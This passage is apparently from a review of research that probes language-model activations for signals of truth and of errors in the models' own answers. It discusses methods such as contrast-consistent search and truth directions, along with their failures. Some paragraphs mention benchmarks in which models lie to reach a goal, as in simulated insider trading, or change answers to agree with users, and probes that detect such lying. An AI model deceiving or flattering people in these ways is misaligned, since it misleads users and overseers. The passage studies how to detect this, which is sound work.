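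Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, offer several replies to the objection that a model trained only on text has no connection to the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's activations, so a long causal chain connects the activations to cats. A representation also doesn't have to be directly caused by its object. A barometer reading represents a coming storm because falling pressure produces both. Many current models also learn from images, so the objection would not apply to them in the same form.

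Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a clever octopus listens to messages between two islands it has never seen. They are unsure what the octopus could represent, but point out that it could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists infer things too small to see. They cite a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues as evidence that networks can do something similar. In that experiment, transformers trained on sequences generated by a process with hidden states developed activations whose geometry matched the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those states.

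A second common objection is that training a model only to predict the next word would not lead it to represent anything else. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could improve prediction, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. They add that human thinking also involves a great deal of statistical learning, and that this does not prove people lack understanding.

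These replies make it plausible that models represent facts about the world. They don't show that models mark statements as true or false, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that basic training doesn't directly reward a model for representing truth. A model needs to represent physics to predict a physics textbook, but it needs to represent whether each sentence is true only if errors in one sentence help predict the sentences that follow.

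### Where falsehoods keep company

If the co-occurrence argument is right, a model benefits from knowing what kind of source it is reading. That is a fact about the whole text so far, and it can part from the truth of the latest sentence. Suppose that careful sources make true statements 95% of the time, careless ones 60% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

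| Text so far | Latest statement | Probability of a careful source |
|---|---|---|
| One true statement | True | 61% |
| One false statement | False | 11% |
| Ten true statements, then a false one | False | 93% |
| Three false statements, then a true one | True | 0.3% |

A signal that tracks a text's source scores true statements above false ones when each statement appears alone, so a probe trained on isolated sentences could be detecting the source rather than truth. In longer texts, the same signal would score an error in an accurate article far above a true sentence in a conspiracy text. Ravfogel's experiments can't distinguish a source signal from a truth signal, because the statements in each example are either all correct or all random.

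The argument still gives some reason to expect a truth signal for individual statements. When a text's style doesn't reveal its source, a model can judge the source only by comparing the text's statements with memorised facts. The model can skip that comparison if the vocabulary or tone identifies the source, as in much conspiracy writing. The prediction is therefore strongest for plain sentences on familiar subjects and weakest for texts with an obvious style.

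Even a signal for individual statements would measure agreement with what the model has memorised. In Ravfogel's data this is the same as truth, because errors are random and the same one rarely recurs. If only 10% of examples were true, the correct attribute would still follow its subject about 10% of the time, while each of the 511 wrong ones would follow it about 0.2% of the time. Myths are different because many people make the same mistake. One of Mácha's examples is the belief that humans use only 10% of their brains. If 60% of writers repeated it and 40% corrected it, a network that memorised the most common answer would treat the correction as the error.

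A larger model might avoid this by learning which writers make which claims. If the writers who reject the myth are also the ones who get chemistry and geography right, they are a better guide than the majority. Joshi and colleagues found some support for this when Alpaca gave more truthful answers about myths, conspiracies and superstitions after training on true answers from other categories, although a general habit of scepticism could also explain the improvement. The method fails when careful writers share the error. Until the 1980s, most doctors attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid, not bacteria. A model trained only on earlier texts would have been more likely to treat this mistake as fact if it had learned to recognise reliable sources.

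## Tests on true and false statements

Most experiments use plain sentences on familiar subjects, such as "The city of Paris is in France". If predicting text produces a truth signal, it should be clearest in sentences like these. Probes trained on some statements from a list often classify the rest almost perfectly. But their accuracy can fall sharply when the statements contain "not", cover another subject or use unusual wording, so researchers disagree about what the probes have found.

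### The first probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on activations to classify statements about topics such as cities and animals. It needed a label for every training statement. Burns and colleagues had published a method in 2022 that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

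loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Tracking any other property that flips within each pair would give an equally low loss. The most obvious is the presence of "not", which Burns and colleagues tried to remove by subtracting the average activation of each half of the pairs from the activations in that half.

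Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways. They used LLaMA-30B, according to their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. The accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probes fell to around 50% on negated statements. A probe that fails when a sentence contains "not" has probably learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences, rather than truth itself.

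### Truth directions in Llama-2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simpler statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They tested whether one direction would separate true from false statements on all three topics, using Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

To decide which activations to probe, Marks and Tegmark gave the 13-billion-parameter model two labelled examples and then the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", to be labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE". They replaced single activations with those from a run that named Toronto instead, which makes the statement true. Replacements at the city's name and at the last position in the prompt changed the model's preference between the labels, as one would expect. Replacements at the statement's last word and full stop also changed it, so they took their vectors from there.

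In the two larger models, true and false statements on one topic separated along the directions in which the activations varied most, without training on labels. How well these directions agreed between topics depended on the model's size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, comparisons between numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, as they would if the model represented only whether the first number is bigger. In the largest model, both kinds of statement separated in the same direction.

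Probes that seem to detect truth might instead be detecting how plausible a statement is. Llama-2-70B tends to give true statements about cities a higher probability than false ones, with a correlation of 0.85 between truth and probability. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in", even though "France" makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. It did well on statements where truth and probability are positively correlated, but worse than chance on some where the correlation is negative. Plausibility alone therefore can't explain the probes that worked on both kinds of statement.

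They then tested whether the model uses the directions. They scaled each direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as judged by the probe. The model had to label statements about Spanish words as true or false, and they added the direction while it processed false statements and subtracted it for true ones. Suppose the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a gap of 1.2. An intervention that raises the average for false statements to 0.3 closes 0.9 of that gap and scores 0.75. A score of 1 means that the model labels altered statements as confidently as genuine ones.

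| Training data and type of direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities with negations, fitted probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text, fitted probe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

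The directions came from statements about cities, so their effect on statements about Spanish words is good evidence that the two subjects share a signal. However, the difference-of-means direction for likely text was also quite effective, although it classifies truth badly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true statements about Spanish words are also much more likely than false ones. A large effect on the labels is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth. The prompt asked the model to judge each statement, so the experiment shows that the model uses these activations to make such judgments, but not whether it uses them in ordinary writing.

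### How "not" reverses a probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures on negated statements with two directions instead of one. In simplified form, the activation for a statement is

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, which contains "not". The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning depends on polarity.

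| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The product τp is 1 whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, with or without "not". So t_P behaves like a signal that the two names belong together. This resembles "close association", a feature that Marks and Tegmark had suggested their probes might detect instead of truth.

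The formula predicts when a probe will fail. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the difference between true and false lies along t_G − t_P. The dot product of the two is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negated statements. If they have the same length, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if t_P is longer, it ranks the false ones above the true ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements removes the problem, because t_P then cancels out of the average difference between true and false statements. The summary of *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built on this idea was 94% accurate on simple statements, and that the two-dimensional pattern appeared in Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B.

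Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the relative importance of t_P and t_G changes between layers. At layer 7, t_P explains about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explains about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explains more and t_P explains less. The two-dimensional pattern therefore seems to be a stage in the model's computation rather than a fixed feature of how it represents truth.

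The probes behave as the formula predicts. From layer 4, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities separates true from false almost perfectly on other affirmative statements. At layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements is close to 0, which means it nearly always ranks false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, it works on both affirmative and negated statements.

The early probes seem to detect whether the things a statement mentions are associated with each other. Poulis and colleagues conclude that these probes mainly detect polarity, but polarity can't fully explain the results, since affirmative statements all have the same polarity and the probe still separates the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly. By layer 4 the model represents the association between Paris and France, but it combines this with "not" only several layers later. An early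 probe can therefore use real knowledge about Paris without detecting whether the sentence is true.

### From one fact to counting

Poulis and colleagues designed nine tasks to test how far a truth direction extends beyond simple facts. Six (F0 to F5) use the same knowledge about where cities are, so a failure on the harder ones is unlikely to come from missing facts. The other three (A1 to A3) use sums, and the false sums are off by 1 to 10.

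| Task | What it requires | Example of a true statement | Variance along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| F1 | One fact and "not" | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly two of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | 3.3% |
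| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany | 1.1% |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly two of six are in Germany and one in Greece | 1.1% |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

The last column gives the share of all variation in Llama-3.1-8B's layer 25 activations that lies along the direction of a probe trained on that task. A probe can work even when this share is small, as the probe for A1 was accurate with only 1%. But other differences between the statements can then interfere much more.

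Probes for F0 to F3 became almost perfect in early to middle layers, while those for harder counting and arithmetic improved only in late layers. F3 involves counting, but a model can solve it by checking two facts, as in F2. Accuracy dropped with three cities, where that shortcut no longer works, and fell only slightly further with four or five. A probe trained and tested on F4 had an AUROC of about 0.82, but a probe trained on F3 scored only 0.57 on F4. True and false counts over five cities therefore differ mostly along a different direction from the one the F3 probe learned.

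Arithmetic gave both the best and the worst results. A probe trained on A1 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2, although "37 + 15 = 52" has very little in common with a sentence about Paris. This transfer is some of the best evidence for a shared truth signal. A signal for surprising endings might link a wrong sum to a wrong country, but it would fail on negated statements, where the more surprising country makes the sentence true. The A1 probe did much worse on the longer sums in A2 and worse still on those in A3, and a probe trained on A2 stayed below 0.65 on A3.

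Poulis and colleagues argue that the models' inability to judge the statements can't explain the failure on F4, because a probe trained on F4 works to some extent. This argument is reasonable for F4 but less convincing for A3, where one of the probes reached only 0.59 even on its own task. A small model may be unable to finish a three-step sum before the statement ends. If it hasn't computed that the answer is 13, it can't represent whether the statement is true, and a probe has nothing to detect. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could judge the same statements when asked, so the results may reflect the limits of what these models can compute without writing out their working. Harder statements are also longer, which could contribute to the results.

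The drop on harder counting tasks appeared in all four models that Poulis and colleagues tested: the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

### Asking the model for a verdict

In these experiments the model only reads the statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and took the vector at the end. For F0 to F2, the new probe directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones. A low cosine similarity can be misleading, but the transfer tests also suggested that the directions differed. Probes trained without the question lost a lot of accuracy at some layers on F0 and F1, and consistently on F3 to F5. Arithmetic probes were less affected.

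Probes trained on prompts with a question had similar directions whether the question asked for "true" or "false" or for "yes" or "no". They also transferred better from arithmetic to facts than probes trained without a question. The A1 probe's average AUROC on F0–F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the A2 probe, which had transferred poorly, reached 0.96.

Control prompts help identify what shifted the directions. Replacing the final colon with a full stop changed little. Leaving out "Answer" brought the directions back close to the originals, so the question alone isn't enough. A nonsense sentence followed by "Answer:" also shifted the directions, but less, and didn't improve transfer. The full shift seems to require both a request for a verdict and a place to give it. At that place, the model is preparing its reply, so the probe may detect the reply as much as any judgement the model makes when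 it only reads a statement. However, the similarity between "true" and "yes" prompts suggests that the signal isn't specific to one word.

### True, false and neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad question three assumptions behind most of these probes:

- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis.
- The researchers' labels match what the model has learned.
- The signal is at the last token.

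Their alternative probe uses every token of a statement. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can be true or false, so training focuses on the part that completes the claim. It finds the most informative tokens and then fits a linear classifier to them. A final step turns the scores from three such classifiers, for "true", "false" and "neither", into probabilities. Conformal prediction produces a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, and a set with several labels indicates uncertainty.

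They tested it on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The "neither" statements contained invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified these as true or false with high confidence, even with an added rule for marking uncertain cases as "neither". The three-way probe did better and transferred better between subjects. Asking the models directly was also unreliable, because they tended to favour one answer. For example, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct answered "false" too often.

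Part of this advantage comes from how the older probes were tested. In one version of the test, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied them to every token and used the highest score, although those probes had been trained only on the last token. But the older probes also did worse when tested on the last token alone. In that test, a three-way linear classifier trained on the last token did about as well as the new probe, so learning "neither" as a separate class seems to matter more than looking at every token, at least within a single subject.

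Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood as opposites, because the directions for "true" and "false" were far from opposite. This doesn't follow, since each classifier also has to exclude the "neither" statements. Suppose activations have one number for truth and another for familiarity, with average values of (1, 1) for true statements, (−1, 1) for false ones and (0, −1) for invented names. Truth and falsehood are exact opposites on the first number. Subtracting the mean of the other statements from the mean of the true ones gives (1.5, 1), and doing the same for the false ones gives (−1.5, 1). The cosine similarity of these two directions is −0.38, whereas exact opposites would have −1. The result is compatible with a single truth axis alongside a signal for unfamiliar names.

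The probe's directions affect the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stopped each statement just before its last part, moved the activation along the "true" direction and compared the effects on the correct ending and a random one. With their probe, the two effects differed by 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for a difference-of-means probe and 0.41 for the method of Bürger and colleagues. These figures are absolute values, so they show that the direction affects correct endings differently from random ones, but not whether moving towards "true" makes the correct ending more likely.

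### Stability under new assumptions

One test, described earlier with Leitgeb's theory of belief, relabels some "neither" statements as true and retrains the probe. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) applied it to 21 models with the three-way probe in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, the newest version of that work. They counted the true statements that the probe classified as true before retraining but not after. The typical share was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings.

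Prompting had a much larger effect. When Dies and colleagues placed 100 statements with invented names before a question about a real city, the typical model stopped labelling as true just over half of the statements it had correctly labelled true. With 100 statements from fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, the share was 27%. For word meanings, it was 49% to 67% with invented words and 34% with words from fiction. The researchers conclude that unfamiliar material makes a model's judgements less stable.

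These results don't show a stable inner belief beneath unstable answers. Only the added sentences change the model's activations, and Dies and colleagues did not apply the original probe to activations from the longer prompts. Withdrawn verdicts also include changes from "true" to "neither", which may be sensible after a page full of nonsense. But the probe's small numbers do show that the boundary between true and false statements depends little on how researchers label the invented statements.

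### Typos, translation and unusual word order

A probe may fail on reworded statements because it learned the wrong direction or because the model no longer separates true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these causes by retraining the probes on each altered version of the statements. If a probe trained and tested on statements with typos still does badly, the failure can't be due to training on the unaltered statements.

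They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of statements or question-answer pairs. The changes included typos, extra punctuation, negation, translation into French and Spanish, and unusual word order like that of Yoda in *Star Wars*. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Higher values mean less predictable text. Haller and colleagues confirmed that perplexity reflects how often similar word sequences occur in the training text of the OLMo models, which is public.

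On the original statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. Their scores fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text more surprising. When the model was asked directly, its answers deteriorated even faster. On MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, the probes' scores fell about as steeply on questions the model had answered correctly as on the full set, so the decline wasn't limited to facts the model didn't know.

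However, when Haller and colleagues trained a non-linear probe like Azaria and Mitchell's on negated statements, it separated true from false as well as it did for the original statements. The model's representations therefore still contained the information, and the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found was in the probe.

Translation barely raised perplexity, yet it reduced AUROC more than other changes of similar perplexity, so familiarity with the wording can't fully explain the drop. Models may separate true from false less clearly in French and Spanish, but the translations came from another program, whose mistakes could have changed some of the facts. Severe typos can also make a name unrecognisable. The method assumes that the meaning stays the same, but in both cases some of the drop may come from statements whose meaning was changed or lost.

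Familiarity with a subject doesn't explain the differences between subjects either. Statements about US history were less surprising to the model than many others, but their probe scores fell steeply, while scores for electrical engineering fell less. Sentence length may be part of the reason, since scores sometimes fell more for subjects with longer sentences.

Llama-3.1-70B was the least robust model and Gemma-3-4B the most. Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions generalise better in larger models, but they tested transfer between clean statements on different subjects, so the two results may not conflict. The ranking is also uncertain. Each model's perplexity scores were computed with that model, and larger models usually give text lower perplexity, so the same loss of accuracy over a narrower range could look like a steeper decline. A retrained probe can also overfit more easily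 on larger models because their vectors are longer.

### One direction or many

Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work on a single subject. They collected five types of statement:

| Type | Example of a "true" statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
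| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on that type and transferred well to the others. This is strong evidence that the five types share a representation, but it also makes it less likely that the representation is of factual truth. Frodo is fictional, so a statement that he carried something is not factually true, and a report of honest testimony counts as "true" here only because people approve of the behaviour. A direction that works for all five types might represent something broader, such as whether people would accept a sentence as correct in its context.

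Ying and colleagues also tried existing tests that encourage a model to lie to reach a goal, as in simulated insider trading, and the probes transferred to most of these. They did not transfer to two new tests. In one, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues counted false statements as the expected behaviour and true ones as lies, so a probe that tracked literal truth despite the instruction would have scored close to 0, and one that tracked the expected behaviour close to 1. The typical score was about 0.55. The probes did equally badly on the other test, which was to detect when a model changes its answer to agree with the user. On that test, probes from four of the five types reached 0.74 in the base model but only 0.62 in the chat version, so training as an assistant seems to move this kind of falsehood further from the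 rest.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists even where a probe trained on one dataset fails on another. In a geometric sense it does, but the model need not have a common truth signal. Suppose the model encoded truth in geography along direction a and in arithmetic along a perpendicular direction b, with neither subject varying along the other's direction. A probe pointing along a + b would then classify both perfectly, a possibility Ying and colleagues mention. Success on a subject missing from the training data is better evidence, because the probe was not fitted to it.

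To find directions specific to one subject, they trained a probe on all subjects together, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this five times. After removing directions shared by smaller groups of subjects, they trained probes on one subject at a time. These probes still worked on their own subject but were near chance on the others. In another experiment, they erased everything a linear probe could use to separate true from false statements of one type. Probes trained on the other types still worked on the types they were trained on, but now transferred to some types and not to others. A model can therefore have one signal shared across many kinds of statements and separate signals that each apply to only a few, which would explain why some researchers found that probes transferred well and others found that they hardly transferred at all.

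On 1,024 factual questions, Ying and colleagues compared the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the right answer with the probability it gave to a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Adding a local, subject-specific direction raised the odds in favour of the right answer by about 5% on average, while adding the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small. The general direction was also derived from the data on agreeing with users, which may have made it unsuitable for factual questions.

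### Truth, common belief and larger models

A probe trained on sums also works on negated sentences about cities, which surface wording can't explain. Some probes succeed even where true statements are less probable than false ones, so plausibility can't explain their success. It is much harder to rule out that probes detect what people commonly believe. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't separate common belief from truth, since nobody disputes which country Paris is in. The same is true of the cities and sums that Poulis and colleagues used.

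Myths are a natural way to test whether a probe tracks truth or common belief. Haller and colleagues included TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and their non-linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.75 on all four datasets before any rewording. But Marín's classifier scored close to 0.75 on TruthfulQA using ordinary text embeddings, possibly by detecting style alone. A better test would match myths and corrections for length and tone, include negated versions of both, and use a probe trained only on plain facts. If the probe ranked the corrections above the myths, common belief would no longer explain the result.

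The evidence also comes mostly from small or older models. The largest in these studies have about 70 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 15 billion. Few people outside the leading companies can access the activations of frontier models, and there seems to be no comparable published test of statement truth in such a model. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes, with 31 open models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts gave the models a reason to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. But those experiments tested whether a model was lying in its own answers, so they don't show whether larger models separate true from false statements more clearly when they only read them.

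## Tests on the model's own answers

If a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, its activations might contain a sign that the answer is wrong, even if the text shows no doubt. To look for such signs, researchers have a model answer many questions, mark each answer as right or wrong, and train a probe to predict the marks from the activations.

A probe that accurately predicts whether a model's answers are correct may rely on information that is also available from the output. Wrong answers often have a low probability, vary between samples (which semantic entropy measures) or have an unusual length or form. A probe is evidence of extra information in the activations only if it does better than a good prediction from the output and its probabilities. Much of the disagreement in this research arises because researchers compare their probes with different baselines.

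### Evidence for hidden knowledge

Orgad, Toker and colleagues reported the best-known positive result in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). They found that signs of an error are strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Sydney" in "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a city on the coast", rather than at the end of the sentence. Probes at these tokens detected errors better than the model's token probabilities did. The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. The probe sometimes picked the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one much more often.

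Orgad and colleagues found that the probes were much less useful on tasks they hadn't been trained on, where they rarely did better than token probabilities. They concluded that models have several signals for correctness, which apply to different kinds of task, rather than one universal signal.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave a formal definition of hidden knowledge. Take a question q with some correct answers a and some wrong answers b, and let S be any score for how likely an answer is to be right. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that score, is

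K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of all pairs)

Suppose "NYC" and "New York City" are correct and "Boston", "Chicago" and "Dallas" are wrong, which gives six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the score ranks "NYC" above all three wrong answers and "New York City" above only two, K is 5/6, or 0.83. An external score may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

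Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with about seven to nine billion parameters on 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. The external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. A linear probe beat all three scores in every model. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

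This is stronger evidence than most, because K compares answers to the same question, so a probe cannot score higher by recognising that a question is hard. However, the definition requires an internal score to beat every external score, and the experiment included only three. The comparison was also uneven, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, whereas the external scores had no training. Some of the gap may therefore come from the probe learning from its labels what good answers to such questions look like.

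### Estimating economic statistics

In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) found a similar gap for numbers. They gave language models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", then compared the number the language model wrote with an estimate from a linear model trained on the language model's activations at the last token. For data on US counties, they trained the linear model on some states and tested it on others, so it could not succeed by learning typical values for each state.

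For common statistics such as population, the written answers were at least as good as the linear estimates. The linear model did much better on rarer statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days in arrears. For these, the language model tended to write the same few numbers for many counties, while the linear estimates varied from county to county. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the linear estimates' rank correlation with the true figures was on average about 16 percentage points higher than that of the written answers. The linear model usually needed only a few dozen labelled examples.

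Buckmann and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on it. QwQ-32B used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer instead of 8, but it clearly improved only on the three county statistics where Qwen 2.5 had done worst. A linear model on Qwen 2.5's activations still outperformed both models' written answers on most statistics.

These results could arise even if the language model has no hidden estimate of each county's mortgage arrears. Its activations may record that a county is poor, rural or close to a large city, and the linear model then learns from the labelled examples how such traits relate to arrears. In that case, the language model would have the information needed for a good estimate but not combine it into one. The transfer tests support this explanation, because a linear model trained on other statistics usually did worse than the language model's written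 answers.

Buckmann and colleagues also trained a small neural network without using correct figures for the target statistic. They used correct figures for other statistics, together with the language model's own written guesses for the target. The network's estimates beat those guesses by 7.2 percentage points on average, probably because training on guesses for many counties averaged out some of the individual errors.

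### Better use of the output

An apparent gap can also come from a weak measure of the output. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested five models with one to eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They used 50 labelled questions to build a difference-of-means direction that separates right options from wrong ones. For each new question, they chose the option whose activation scored highest along that direction. On factual questions, this method was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than choosing the option with the highest probability.

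But an option's probability is a poor measure of whether the model represents it as correct, because the probability also depends on the option's length and how common its wording is. The direction also used 50 labelled questions, while the probabilities used none. The gain therefore doesn't show that activations reveal more than a good predictor built from the output would.

The direction's advantage was largest on TruthfulQA, at 38 to 52 points. The wrong options there are common misconceptions, so a model trained to predict text may give them a high probability. Marín pointed out that a direction built from labelled TruthfulQA questions can also pick up the longer, more cautious style of the true answers. Its success is therefore poor evidence that the model internally represents the misconceptions as false.

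The directions also seem to differ between tasks. Armstrong and colleagues built separate directions from school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. In two of the smaller models, the absolute cosine similarity between any two of these directions was at most 0.15, while in Gemma-2-2B they overlapped somewhat more. They infer that models keep different kinds of correctness in independent subspaces. Noise in the estimates also lowers cosine similarity, so low values are weak evidence for this, especially when the directions are estimated from only 50 questions. In transfer tests, which are more informative, the science direction worked on related subjects but not on TruthfulQA. This fits what Orgad and colleagues found with trained probes.

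Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured what activations add to a combination of output signals. They trained a separate predictor on each of five kinds of information: the answer itself, its form, its text, the prompt, and a group of signals from token probabilities and repeated samples. Another classifier combined the five predictions. The researchers then added a sixth prediction, from the activations, and calculated

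gain = AUROC(output and activations) − AUROC(output alone)

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two computer security tasks. The models had to recall the catalogue number of a software weakness or attack technique from its description, and to answer multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Output alone | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, catalogue numbers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
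| Llama, catalogue numbers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains were statistically significant, so the activations contained some information about errors that the output did not. The gains for catalogue numbers look negligible partly because the output already predicted errors almost perfectly. Adding activations closed about 14% of the remaining gap to perfect prediction for both models on that task, compared with 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice. The catalogue task is also an odd test of correctness, because an answer counted as an error only if it contained a number that did not exist, so a real number for the wrong weakness counted as correct.

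Llama usually explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues included the full explanation in the output baseline, Llama's gain on multiple choice fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Leaving out the token probabilities and repeated samples raised the gain for both models but made the final predictions worse. A large gain can therefore simply mean that the baseline ignored useful information in the output.

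### Recognising a hard question

Some probes read the activations before the model has written anything. They can predict whether an answer will be correct from the difficulty of the question, without detecting anything about how the model will answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe predicted whether a program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. But prompt length is only a rough guide to difficulty, so the probe may have done better just by measuring difficulty more accurately.

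*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) includes question difficulty in the baseline. Activations from early in the model's reasoning added little to this baseline when the test compared answers to different questions. They could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

Another way to control for question difficulty is to train a probe on a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. If a Llama model's activations predict Qwen's mistakes as well as Qwen's own activations do, the probe has not found information available only in Qwen. On the full test sets, the other models' activations usually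 predicted correctness about as well as the model's own.

However, the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a sign that Llama will answer correctly also helps to predict whether Qwen will. Ashuach and colleagues removed this overlap by testing the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations then had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none on maths. This makes sense if models memorise different facts but have difficulty with the same maths problems.

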